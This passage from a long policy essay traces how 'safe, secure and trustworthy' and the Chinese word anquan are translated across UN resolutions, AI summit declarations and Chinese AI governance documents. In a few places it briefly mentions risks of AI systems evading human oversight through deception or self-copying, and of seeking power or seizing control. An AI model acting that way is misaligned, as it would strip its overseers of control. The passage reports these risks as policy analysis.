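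The formula and the UN phrase share their first two Chinese adjectives, but the formula's third is *kekong* (可控), "controllable", which covers human control over a system and perhaps state control. The word is missing from the July resolution in both English and Chinese. China may not have asked for it, or may have asked and failed. The simplest explanation is that Chinese diplomats needed a text that everyone would accept within months, and every government had already accepted the March phrase.

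China kept its own formula in its own documents, even in the action plan that its ambassador sent to the UN in October 2024, which was intended to carry out resolution 78/311. One of the plan's Chinese headings reads 确保人工智能安全可靠可控, "ensure that AI is *anquan*, *kekao* and controllable". Only the third adjective differs from those in the Chinese text of the resolution.

### Whether the translations became fixed

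UN practice makes an early translation hard to change. When the Assembly refers to an earlier resolution, it cites the title, and translators must copy that title as the UN published it. The Chinese translators of the July draft therefore had to write 安全、可靠和值得信赖 in the preamble, whether or not they thought *kekao* was the right word for "secure". If they had chosen a more exact word in the body, the same English phrase would have had two Chinese translations in a four-page document.

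The Spanish version of the July draft cites the March resolution under its final title, which has *seguros y fiables*, rather than the draft title, which had *protegidos* ("protected"). The editors' decision of early April thus became the standard in less than three months, and resolution 79/325 of August 2025, on the scientific panel and an annual global dialogue on AI governance, still followed it.

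The best indication for Chinese is the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader UN agreement, the Pact for the Future. The compact covers digital technology as a whole, and its goal is "an inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe and secure digital future for all". This phrase uses "safe and secure" without "trustworthy", so a translator could have translated it afresh.

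The Chinese text of the 2025 action plan promises to carry out the compact and paraphrases this goal. It uses the same adjectives in the same order, with 安全和可靠 (*anquan* and *kekao*) for "safe and secure". These words probably come from the compact's official Chinese version, which would mean that *kekao* had spread from "safe, secure and trustworthy" to the shorter pair. This is an inference from a Chinese policy document, and the drafters could have chosen the familiar idiom themselves.

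The official English of that sentence translates *kekao* as both "reliability" and "secure". The Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has AI's "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" in the first half and a "fair, safe, and secure" future in the second. The translator gave *kekao* its ordinary meaning in the first half, but evidently recognised a quotation from the UN in the second and restored the UN's English.

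A reader who does not recognize the quotation translates the two adjectives differently. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published its own translation of the plan, which has "secure, and trustworthy". This is a reasonable translation of the Chinese, but it renders *anquan* as "secure" and *kekao* as "trustworthy", so it loses "safe" from a phrase that began in English as "safe and secure".

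The pair also appears where no resolution requires it. In July 2025 the Secretary-General reported on ways to pay for AI capacity-building, including a proposed global fund of one to three billion dollars. The UN General Assembly's Chinese version, again a translation from English, proposes giving poorer countries 安全可靠的计算资源, "*anquan* and *kekao* computing resources", for their experiments, though it does not contain the three adjectives. The codes on its first page run from 3 to 28 July, so the translators had more time than the two or three days they were given for the 2024 draft. A finance ministry applying for these resources could not tell from the Chinese alone whether the UN was offering "safe and secure" or "secure and reliable" ones.

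## The Seoul and Paris summit statements

Governments first used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" at an AI summit in Seoul, two months after the first UN resolution. It appears in all three texts they issued there on 21 and 22 May 2024. The earlier Bletchley Declaration does not contain the word "secure". Governments used the phrase again in the Paris statement of February 2025, which exists in one English version and two French ones.

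### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit. On the first day, leaders met by video and agreed on a declaration, with an annex about cooperation between government bodies that study AI safety. Ministers issued a separate, much longer statement the next day. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three texts in English.

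| Text | Date | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union |
| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science (the annex) | 21 May 2024 | the same ten countries and the European Union |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | the same ten countries and the European Union, with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates |

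China attended the Seoul summit but adopted none of its statements. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions but not among those that adopted the ministers' statement. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese firm among the 16 companies that made safety commitments at the summit.

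The three adjectives probably do not explain China's absence. China had sponsored the March resolution, and about five weeks after Seoul it submitted its own UN draft with the same phrase. The leaders' declaration also commits its participants to "democratic values", which would have been harder for China to accept, but the ministers did not repeat those words.

### What the Seoul texts mean by security

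The table counts words in the body of each English text, including the names of events and institutions but not titles or headings. It includes the Paris statement for comparison.

| Word | Seoul Declaration | Statement of intent | Ministerial statement | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| secure | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| safety | 8 | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| security | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

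In these texts, "secure" appears only beside "safe". The leaders' declaration uses it twice, once in the title of the March UN resolution, which the leaders welcomed. Their shorter description of good AI was "safe, innovative and inclusive", which is also in the title of UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Since Bletchley, the hosts had added innovation and inclusivity to safety as themes, but not security.

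The Seoul Ministerial Statement gives more space to security. Four of its six uses of the noun are in the phrase "safety and security", and the other two are in "UN Security Council" and "food and energy security". The statement doesn't separate safety from security, because it gives a single list of principles for "AI safety and security", including transparency, explainability, privacy, human oversight and data protection, without indicating which principle serves which aim. Data protection is plainly about security, at least in part, while explainability mostly helps people find mistakes.

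Much of the security content comes under the heading "Safety" and does not use the word "security". The ministers wrote that governments might judge a frontier model partly by its "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation". They named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk:

- helping non-state actors to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons;
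- evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The first involves deliberate misuse by people, so it is a security matter in the sense used here, and the second is a safety matter. The ministers came close to making the same distinction when they wrote of preventing "the misuse or misalignment" of advanced models. Their wording is clearer than the equivalent passage in the Bletchley Declaration, but they still treated both misuse and misalignment as parts of safety.

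At least one press report grouped the dangers in the same way. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) called AI safety the main agenda item, then listed AI helping with weapons and evading human oversight as examples of the risks.

The statement of intent uses "security" once, in a call for "appropriate research security practices". Research security usually means protecting research from theft and covert foreign influence. The phrase comes last in a long list of possible joint activities, most of which involve sharing information, so it works as a caution that governments exchanging test methods and data should take some care about who else could get them.

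### Korean and French versions

No official Korean text of the three documents has been found, although the host government may well have issued one. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, is in English.

A Korean translator could have used separate words for safety and security. *Anjeon* (안전) is the ordinary word for safety, *boan* (보안) covers the security of information and buildings, and *anbo* (안보) is national security. *Boan* and *anbo* are the Korean readings of *bao'an* and *anbao*, the IAEA's Chinese words for nuclear security. The Korean name of the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit, held in Seoul, used *anbo*. Korean speakers, unlike Chinese speakers, could therefore tell from the names that the nuclear meeting was about security and the Bletchley meeting about safety.

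No French version from the Canadian or French government has turned up either. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, a research foundation, gave the declaration's title in French as *Déclaration de Séoul pour une IA sûre, novatrice et inclusive*. The title does not include "secure", the harder word to translate, so it doesn't show how that word would be rendered.

### Four Japanese words for "security"

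Japan is the only participant with available translations of all three texts. Its foreign ministry translated the leaders' declaration and the statement of intent, and marked both translations as provisional. Its communications ministry posted the ministerial statement in Japanese. That ministry's English notice about the meeting attached the statement labelled "Original", which suggests that the ministers agreed on the text in English.

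Both ministries translated "safe, secure and trustworthy" as 安全、安心で信頼できる (*anzen, anshin de shinrai dekiru*), the usual Japanese version since the G7's Hiroshima Process. They translated the noun "security" much less consistently.

| English | Where it occurs | Japanese | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| secure | the three adjectives, in all three texts | 安心 (*anshin*) | giving peace of mind |
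| AI safety and security | ministerial statement, 1.1 and 1.3 | AIの安全性 with 安心 (*anshin*) | AI's safety and peace of mind |
| safety and security | ministerial statement, 1.5 and 1.6 | 安全性 with セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*) | safety and security |
| energy security | ministerial statement, 3.3 | エネルギー安全保障 (*anzen hosho*) | guaranteed safety of energy supply |
| research security | statement of intent, 2.4 | 研究安全性 (*kenkyu anzensei*) | research safety |

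*Anshin* describes how people feel. Patients who do not know that their hospital's chatbot runs on a badly protected server may feel *anshin* even though the system is not secure. *Sekyuriti*, borrowed from English, is the normal word among computer specialists and would have covered the server's protection. The translators used it in paragraphs 1.5 and 1.6, a page after translating the same English noun as *anshin*.

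A Japanese reader could therefore find a distinction that is not in the English. In 1.1 and 1.3, principles and diplomacy should bring about peace of mind, while in 1.5 and 1.6, security is a technical matter for developers and safety institutes. The division is sensible, but it probably arose by accident. *Anzen anshin* is a stock pair in Japanese public life, much as *anquan kekao* is in Chinese, and a translator could easily write it out of habit, even in a sentence about computers. Different people may also have translated different paragraphs.

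"Research safety" is a mistranslation because it suggests protection against laboratory accidents rather than theft. Japanese officials have a better term, which adds *sekyuriti* ("security") to the word for research. The foreign ministry had marked the text as provisional, which warned readers to expect errors.

"Misuse" changed more than any of these. The communications ministry twice translated it as 誤用 (*goyo*), which normally means using something wrongly, such as taking a medicine at the wrong time of day. Poisoning someone with the medicine would be 悪用 (*akuyo*), "use for evil". The ministers' English phrase about preventing "misuse or misalignment" became mistaken use and *zure*, an everyday word for a gap or slippage. Both halves of the Japanese phrase sound like accidents, so it no longer suggests a deliberate attacker. The translation of 1.2 still does, because it keeps "malicious"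 and "adversarial".

### How the summit's name lost "safety"

The governments at Bletchley had expected a series of "AI Safety Summits", but only the first had that name. The second was the AI Seoul Summit. The third was called the AI Action Summit in English and the *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* ("summit for action on artificial intelligence") in French.

The leaders at Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, almost eight months before Donald Trump returned to office, so France did not choose the title in response to the change of government in Washington. Neither the English nor the French name contains a word for "safety", so the word was not lost in translation.

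The press kit for the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris describes five "work tracks": public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mainly under trust. The summit's French name also had the small practical advantage of avoiding the word *sécurité*, since a *sommet sur la sécurité de l'IA* could be about accidents, hackers or both.

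### The Paris statement in English

Participants in Paris issued the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" on 11 February 2025. It uses the three adjectives twice, each time at the end of a longer list, according to the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025):

- In paragraph 2, the summit's approach will enable AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".
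- In paragraph 3, one of six priorities is to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

The statement does not define any of these qualities. A footnote in the French presidency's copy limits the statement to civil uses of AI, much as the UN resolutions cover only the non-military domain. Most of the text concerns energy, jobs, access to AI and a new platform for public-interest projects. On safety, the participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new ones.

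The Paris statement was written in English and then translated into French, even though France was the host. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), issued by the French president's office, ends with the words "[Traduit de l'anglais]" ("translated from English"). The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to member states dated 7 February, contains a nearly finished English text with "XX" in place of the number of countries. The note's original language is listed as English, though that is not quite proof that the statement inside it was first written in English.

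Between 7 and 11 February, negotiators replaced a sentence about mapping existing work on AI governance with one taking note of discussions in international forums, but they did not change either list of adjectives.

### Two French versions

Canada issued its own French text on 12 February, one day after the French presidency. *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which the press-release service CNW distributed for the Canadian prime minister's office, repeats whole sentences from the Élysée's version. Both leave out the same comma in *une approche inclusive ouverte et multipartite*. The Canadians almost certainly edited the French presidency's translation instead of starting from the English, so the differences between the two versions show what the Canadians changed.

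| English | Élysée | Canadian prime minister's office |
|---|---|---|
| safe, secure and trustworthy (paragraph 2) | *sûre, sécurisée, digne de confiance* | *sûre, digne de confiance* |
| safe, secure and trustworthy (paragraph 3) | *sûre, sécurisée et digne de confiance* | *sûre, sécuritaire et digne de confiance* |
| open (paragraph 3) | *ouverte à tous*, "open to all" | *ouverte à tous* |
| questions of safety (paragraph 4) | *questions de sécurité* | *questions de sécurité* |
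| Trust and Safety (paragraph 5) | *la confiance et la sécurité* | *la confiance et la sécurité* |
| AI safety (paragraph 5) | *sécurité de l'IA* | *sécurité de l'IA* |

The Élysée used the same three adjectives as the French version of the March UN resolution and kept all three in both paragraphs. The Canadian editor removed *sécurisée* from paragraph 2 but replaced it with *sécuritaire* in paragraph 3. This inconsistency looks more like haste than policy, though the editor may have disliked *sécurisée* because it suggests a password or a locked door.

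The replacement also has a problem, because Canadians commonly use *sécuritaire* to mean "safe". In the Paris text it comes after *sûre*, in the position of "secure". On 6 March 2025, less than a month later, the same government announced an advisory group on "safe and secure" AI. *Le gouvernement annonce le remaniement du Conseil consultatif en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, 2025) gives the group's French name as the *Groupe consultatif sur l'intelligence artificielle sécuritaire et sûre*, with *sécuritaire* in the position of "safe".

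If both translators kept the English order, *sûre* meant "safe" in February and "secure" in March, while *sécuritaire* meant "secure" and then "safe". In that case, Canadian officials use the two words more as a pair in either order than as separate translations of "safe" and "secure". It is therefore unclear which English word is missing from paragraph 2. By the February usage, only "secure" is missing, but by the usage in the advisory group's name, "safe" is.

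Both French versions use *sécurité* four times, always for "safety". French readers find a noun that can mean "security" throughout paragraphs 4 and 5, although the English statement never uses that word. In English, "Trust and Safety" is the usual name for the departments at internet companies that deal with abuse, fraud and harmful posts, and the paragraph containing it goes on to discuss risks to the integrity of information. The French versions drop the capital letters, and *la confiance et la sécurité* sounds like two general virtues.

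Other adjectives changed at least as much. "Open" AI often means that anyone can download the model. The French *ouverte à tous* means that everyone can have access, which a company could provide through a website without releasing the model. The translator may have taken "for all" from the end of the English sentence, where it follows "international frameworks", and attached it to "open". Elsewhere the Canadian editor narrowed the Élysée's *modèles d'IA ouverts*, "open AI models", to *modèles d'IA de source ouverte*, "open-source AI models".

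### Who signed in Paris

Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, including China, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Russia did not sign. This was the first time China accepted "safe, secure and trustworthy" at a summit, though it had already accepted the phrase twice at the UN. No Chinese government translation of the statement has been found.

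An earlier English copy of the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has a longer list of 73 names. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and includes bodies that are not governments, such as the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. It also calls the Global Partnership on AI by its French initials, PMIA, so someone evidently compiled the list in French, although the statement itself began in English.

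The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. Both had adopted all three Seoul texts nine months earlier, though each had changed government since then.

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest public account of the American position in a speech to the summit on 11 February. He said he would discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also cautioned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian states. Vance was openly impatient with safety as a theme for summits, but he did not object to the adjectives "safe" and "secure" or ask for different ones.

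The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement but objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". The second objection concerns security in the sense of protecting a state, and it was a complaint about missing content. The English text does lack this content, since it includes "secure" in two lists of adjectives but contains nothing about what security would require.

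The British objection is a little harder to follow in French, because the Élysée's version uses *sécurité* four times, each time for what English calls "safety". A reader who sees the word in the paragraphs on governance and trust could fairly ask why London thought the participants had neglected security.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement because of how the three adjectives read in any language. The American objection was more closely related to the wording, because it concerned organising diplomacy around safety. But "inclusive" and "sustainable", the adjectives in the statement's title, were probably further from the new administration's priorities than "safe" or "secure".

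### New Delhi, February 2026

India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its closing declaration. They included the United States, the United Kingdom and China, which had not all endorsed the same summit text since Bletchley.

One of the working groups that prepared the summit was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". An English reader might suspect that someone negotiated the change from "safe" to "secure", particularly after Vance's speech in Paris.

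In several other languages, the working group's name and the declaration's heading could look identical. Hindi, which India's central government uses alongside English, has सुरक्षित (*surakshit*) for both "safe" and "secure", so a translator could use it in both places. A Spanish translator could do the same with *segura*, and a Chinese translator with *anquan*.

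## What analysts say the Chinese word allows

Most analysts who worry about one word covering both safety and security are writing about China. Chinese officials use *anquan* for safety, security, national security and the control of online content. The analysts argue that if "AI safety" is translated as *anquan*, China can endorse an international text on AI safety while meaning something broader than other governments do, or something different.

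In this broad sense, *anquan* describes both a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and one that refuses to discuss Taiwan's elections. The governments at Bletchley clearly had the first kind of refusal in mind, and few would knowingly have endorsed the second.

The argument needs evidence of how Chinese policy uses the word, not just dictionary definitions, and evidence that China relied on that use when it endorsed a particular text. Analysts have plenty of evidence about policy, but hardly any of them discuss a specific declaration.

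### How far the word reaches

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that *anquan* covers both the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad and a much broader range of Chinese concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content, without distinguishing between them. He translates it as "safety" or "security" where the meaning is clear and as "safety/security" where it isn't. Sheehan judged from the context that Communist Party leaders who used the formula "*anquan*, reliable and controllable" mainly meant national security and sovereign control over AI, rather than technical safety.

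Some Chinese documents use the word even more broadly. In 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a white paper on AI *anquan*. DigiChina (2019), a Stanford University project, translated excerpts under the title "AI Security White Paper". The paper lists risks including algorithms that nobody can explain, leaks of private data, unemployment, injury to people and threats to the political system. It also covers the use of AI *for* security, such as monitoring public opinion and censoring information, which English speakers would hardly call AI safety.

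The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most useful document for testing the argument because its drafters provided the English version themselves. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the first version in September 2024. The Chinese title, 人工智能安全治理框架, contains *anquan*. TC260's English version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), uses "safety" in the title but "security" in the first principle, which calls for "equal emphasis on development and security". A later heading, "Safety and security risks", uses both words.

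The framework's classification of "AI safety risks" contains all of the following.

| Risk in the official English | What it covers | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| unreliable output | models that present falsehoods as fact | safety |
| stealing and tampering | theft or alteration of a model's parameters | security of a system |
| supply chain security | other countries' export restrictions on chips and software | security of a state |
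| information and content safety | false information, bias, privacy leaks, threats to "ideological security" | partly safety, partly political control |
| misuse of dual-use items | help for non-experts who want nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | security, against misuse |
| AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | systems that copy themselves, seek power and try to seize control from humans | safety |

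"Ideological security" broadly means protecting the Party's official doctrine from challenge. It is in the same classification as loss of control, which is good evidence that *anquan* covers both in Chinese policy. But the official English version also puts both under "safety", so a foreign diplomat who reads past the title can see how broad the category is without knowing Chinese.

TC260 published a second version in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it. The new version has more on weapons, open-source models and loss of control, and includes a proposal for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is domestic, partly because TC260 released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later.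 If they are right, the drafters probably did not add the passages on loss of control just to please foreigners.

The frameworks are voluntary, and the mandatory rules for companies have a narrower focus. According to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, China's standards for generative AI mainly aim to prevent output that the Party finds objectionable. That includes pornography, bullying and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. On political content at least, China's domestic priorities do differ from those of the governments that organised the summits.

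### One word, several English titles

Translators have not settled on "safety" or "security" for *anquan* in titles, so the same document can appear in English under either word. In February 2024 TC260 published technical requirements for generative AI services. CSET translated the title as "Basic Safety Requirements", while *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists it as "Basic Security Requirements". A reader who saw both titles could reasonably think that TC260 had written two documents, one about accidents and one about hackers.

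Official translations vary too. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes in *2024 in Review* (2025) that the official English version used "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents had used "security". As with the Shanghai Declaration of the same month, the English term had changed but the Chinese had not.

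Even specialists who follow the problem closely vary their English wording. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* refers to China's first national standards on "AI security", and *AI Safety in China #23* uses "safety/security oversight" for a new AI provision in the Cybersecurity Law. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, used two forms for the same work in one issue of his newsletter ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, with "AI Safety" in the headline and "AI Safety/Security" in the text. China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, wrote of "AI security risks" in an article on the second version of the framework, which has "Safety" in its English title.

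| Chinese document | English for *anquan* | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT white paper, 2018 | Security | DigiChina |
| TC260 requirements for generative AI, February 2024 | Safety | CSET |
| the same requirements | Security | Wasil and Durgin |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | safety | the Party's official translation |
| TC260 framework, September 2024 | Safety | TC260 |
| national standards for generative AI, 2025 | security | Concordia AI |
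| CAICT evaluations, 2026 | Safety and Safety/Security | ChinAI |

The choice between "safety" and "security" is only loosely related to a document's subject. The requirements of February 2024 deal largely with political content and have been translated using both words. A translated title is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese document is about. Chinese documents on "AI safety" are also hard to count, because the total depends partly on who translated them.

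### The China Media Project's test

Alex Colville made the strongest version of the argument in a July 2025 article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics. The article was about a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had made in December 2024, not about Bletchley, Paris or a UN resolution. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had cited the pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards. Colville thought that Singer and others had wrongly assumed the two sides meant the same thing because they used the same word.

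Most of Colville's evidence comes from the national standards for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025. They require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and to update them at least once a month. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One of the bodies behind the standards helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standards, so Colville inferred that the standards probably reflect what *anquan* mainly meant in the pledge.

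Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models came from Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

- Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and said that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group.
- Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but added government-sponsored ones and a reminder about "national unity".

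Asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that there was no such process.

The answers are good evidence that political control reaches the models themselves. Colville put the question to DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so the evasion probably came from the model's training rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website. But the article reports only two questions, and Colville did not ask the models for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A model that refuses to discuss Taiwan could also refuse to design a pathogen, so the test cannot show that the companies neglect the dangers that foreign readers associate with AI safety.

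The standards are weaker evidence of what the pledge means, because companies that help write censorship rules can still mean something other than censorship when they promise to test for catastrophic risks. According to Concordia AI, the pledge has a section on advancing "frontier safety and security research", including research on AI agents. Its English version also promised "AI safety and security", so foreign readers could see both words. Colville's warning about Chinese priorities is fair, but it doesn't depend on the translation being ambiguous.

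### Two surveys

Other researchers have studied what Chinese institutions and experts do and say about AI risks. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Elmgren and Guest (2024) looked for Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. They reviewed English-language reports on Chinese AI governance, then searched in Chinese on Google, the search engine Sogou and government websites. Their search terms combined 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They included only institutions that performed at least one of the safety institutes' main functions and had close links to the government.

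A search for *anquan* brings up work on both safety and security, so Elmgren and Guest had to check what each institution did. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's testing platform, FlagEval, has a category called "Safety and values". It checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" or harms the national image, and also whether it helps with cyberattacks or other crimes, or reveals private information. An American or British safety institute would consider only some of these checks part of its job.

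TC260's requirements of February 2024 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but set no tests for them. Elmgren and Guest also found that a draft national standard based on the requirements, published three months later, left that language out. The draft standard, the more authoritative of the two documents, kept political content and dropped loss of control, although both have *anquan* in their titles. This change is better evidence of Chinese priorities than a dictionary definition of the word.

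Wasil and Durgin collected public remarks by senior officials and experts in both countries. Their Chinese searches began with the term for artificial general intelligence, and they later added "existential risk" and "alignment." Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. They found that experts in both countries worry about systems that escape human control. The main difference was that the Chinese material also covered speech. In one passage they quote, TC260 tells companies to suspend users who enter "illegal, unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

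Wasil and Durgin say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive, and they deliberately looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their study cannot show how common such views are in China. It does show that these views don't depend on a generous translation of *anquan*, because none of the three Chinese search terms they name contains the word.

They also engage more closely with the international texts than most researchers do, quoting the Bletchley Declaration and the March 2024 UN resolution as joint statements by the United States and China. But they quote only the English, so they do not ask whether a Chinese reader would find the same commitment in the resolution's Chinese text, which uses *kekao* ("reliable") for "secure".

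### What context can settle

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) replies most directly to the argument. It says that in the context of the AI safety summits the intended meaning of the word is "clearly 'AI safety'", although within China it carries both meanings. The passage explains the name of a new network of Chinese research bodies, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network", whose official English name is the "China AI Safety and Development Association". The English name reverses the Chinese order, which puts development first, as does the Party's slogan about balancing development and security. Each audience gets the order it is more used to, and the difference does not come from the meaning of *anquan*.

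Context helps less with the Third Plenum decision. Sheehan noted that the clause on AI appears in a section on national security, in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. Because the decision covers the content of generative AI elsewhere, he was confident that this clause was not about censorship. But other meanings of *anquan* remained possible. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

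Treating AI as a national security matter also does not rule out concern for safety in the English sense. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024), China and Britain both now treat catastrophic AI risks as a national security matter. A government that fears losing control of an advanced system could classify that danger as a matter of either safety or national security. Sheehan and Singer add that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, so the Party has its own reasons to worry about it.

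Chinese research since 2024 also supports the reply. Concordia AI counted about 18 papers a month on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions in 2024, up from about seven a month in 2023. Most were about aligning models with human intent or making them robust against attempts to bypass their safeguards. A report on AI *anquan* by the think tank CAICT, which Ding partly translated in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, lists "value alignment lapses" among the risks. CAICT had included opinion monitoring under *anquan* in 2018, and by the time of this report it was also using the word for misaligned models.

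In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a new version of a platform that monitors risks from frontier models. In September the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian used "AI safety" in the title of an English article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The article refers to the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems.

*Anquan* now clearly includes loss of control, but it is less certain how much weight Chinese institutions give such risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control as a risk but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, because it considers it unlikely in the near term. The first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but according to ChinAI the update for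 early 2025 reported only on hallucination.

### Does the word explain the signature?

The table shows which texts these works discuss and what they say about the word.

| Work | Text or activity it discusses | Main evidence | View of *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Third Plenum decision, and briefly the Bletchley Declaration | Party and government documents | ambiguous, but context often helps |
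| China Media Project | December 2024 company pledge | technical standards and chatbot answers | conceals a priority on political control |
| Elmgren and Guest | work of Chinese institutions | tests, standards and publications | ambiguous, so each institution needs checking |
| Wasil and Durgin | Bletchley Declaration and March 2024 UN resolution, in English | public statements | not discussed |
| DigiChina | the summits in general | use of the word abroad and in China | "safety" at summits, both senses at home |

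Only Sheehan connects doubts about China's sincerity with a specific summit declaration, and his reasons have little to do with translation. The Bletchley Declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had long worried about being excluded from international governance. Signing kept China involved whether or not its leaders shared the concerns in the text. A government whose language had separate words for safety and security could have signed for the same reasons.

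Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, reach a similar view of the new network, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They think the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, though several of the experts involved seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. This explanation also doesn't depend on *anquan* being ambiguous.

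Neither Colville nor Sheehan cites a Chinese official who defended a censorship rule by pointing to the *anquan* commitments in a summit statement. Such a case would be better evidence for the argument. Without one, the argument is about what the word would allow, and the evidence of Chinese priorities fits just as well with a government that understood the English and signed for other reasons.

Some American and Chinese experts have tried to reduce misunderstanding by defining their terms. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, in which each side compiles its own glossary. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides exchanged 20 AI-risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research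 on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has no entry for "safety" or "security", but it defines narrower terms, including "loss of control", a situation in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Officials who disagree about whether *anquan* includes censorship could still use that definition to agree on whether humans had lost control of a particular system.

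## Whether governments have acted on different readings

The argument about *anquan* (安全) concerns what the word would let a government do. In two older disputes, one over land that Israel captured in 1967 and the other over Taiwan, governments have acted on different language versions of a text. They relied on the version that suited them and had a great deal to lose if the other prevailed.

### "Territories" and *des territoires*

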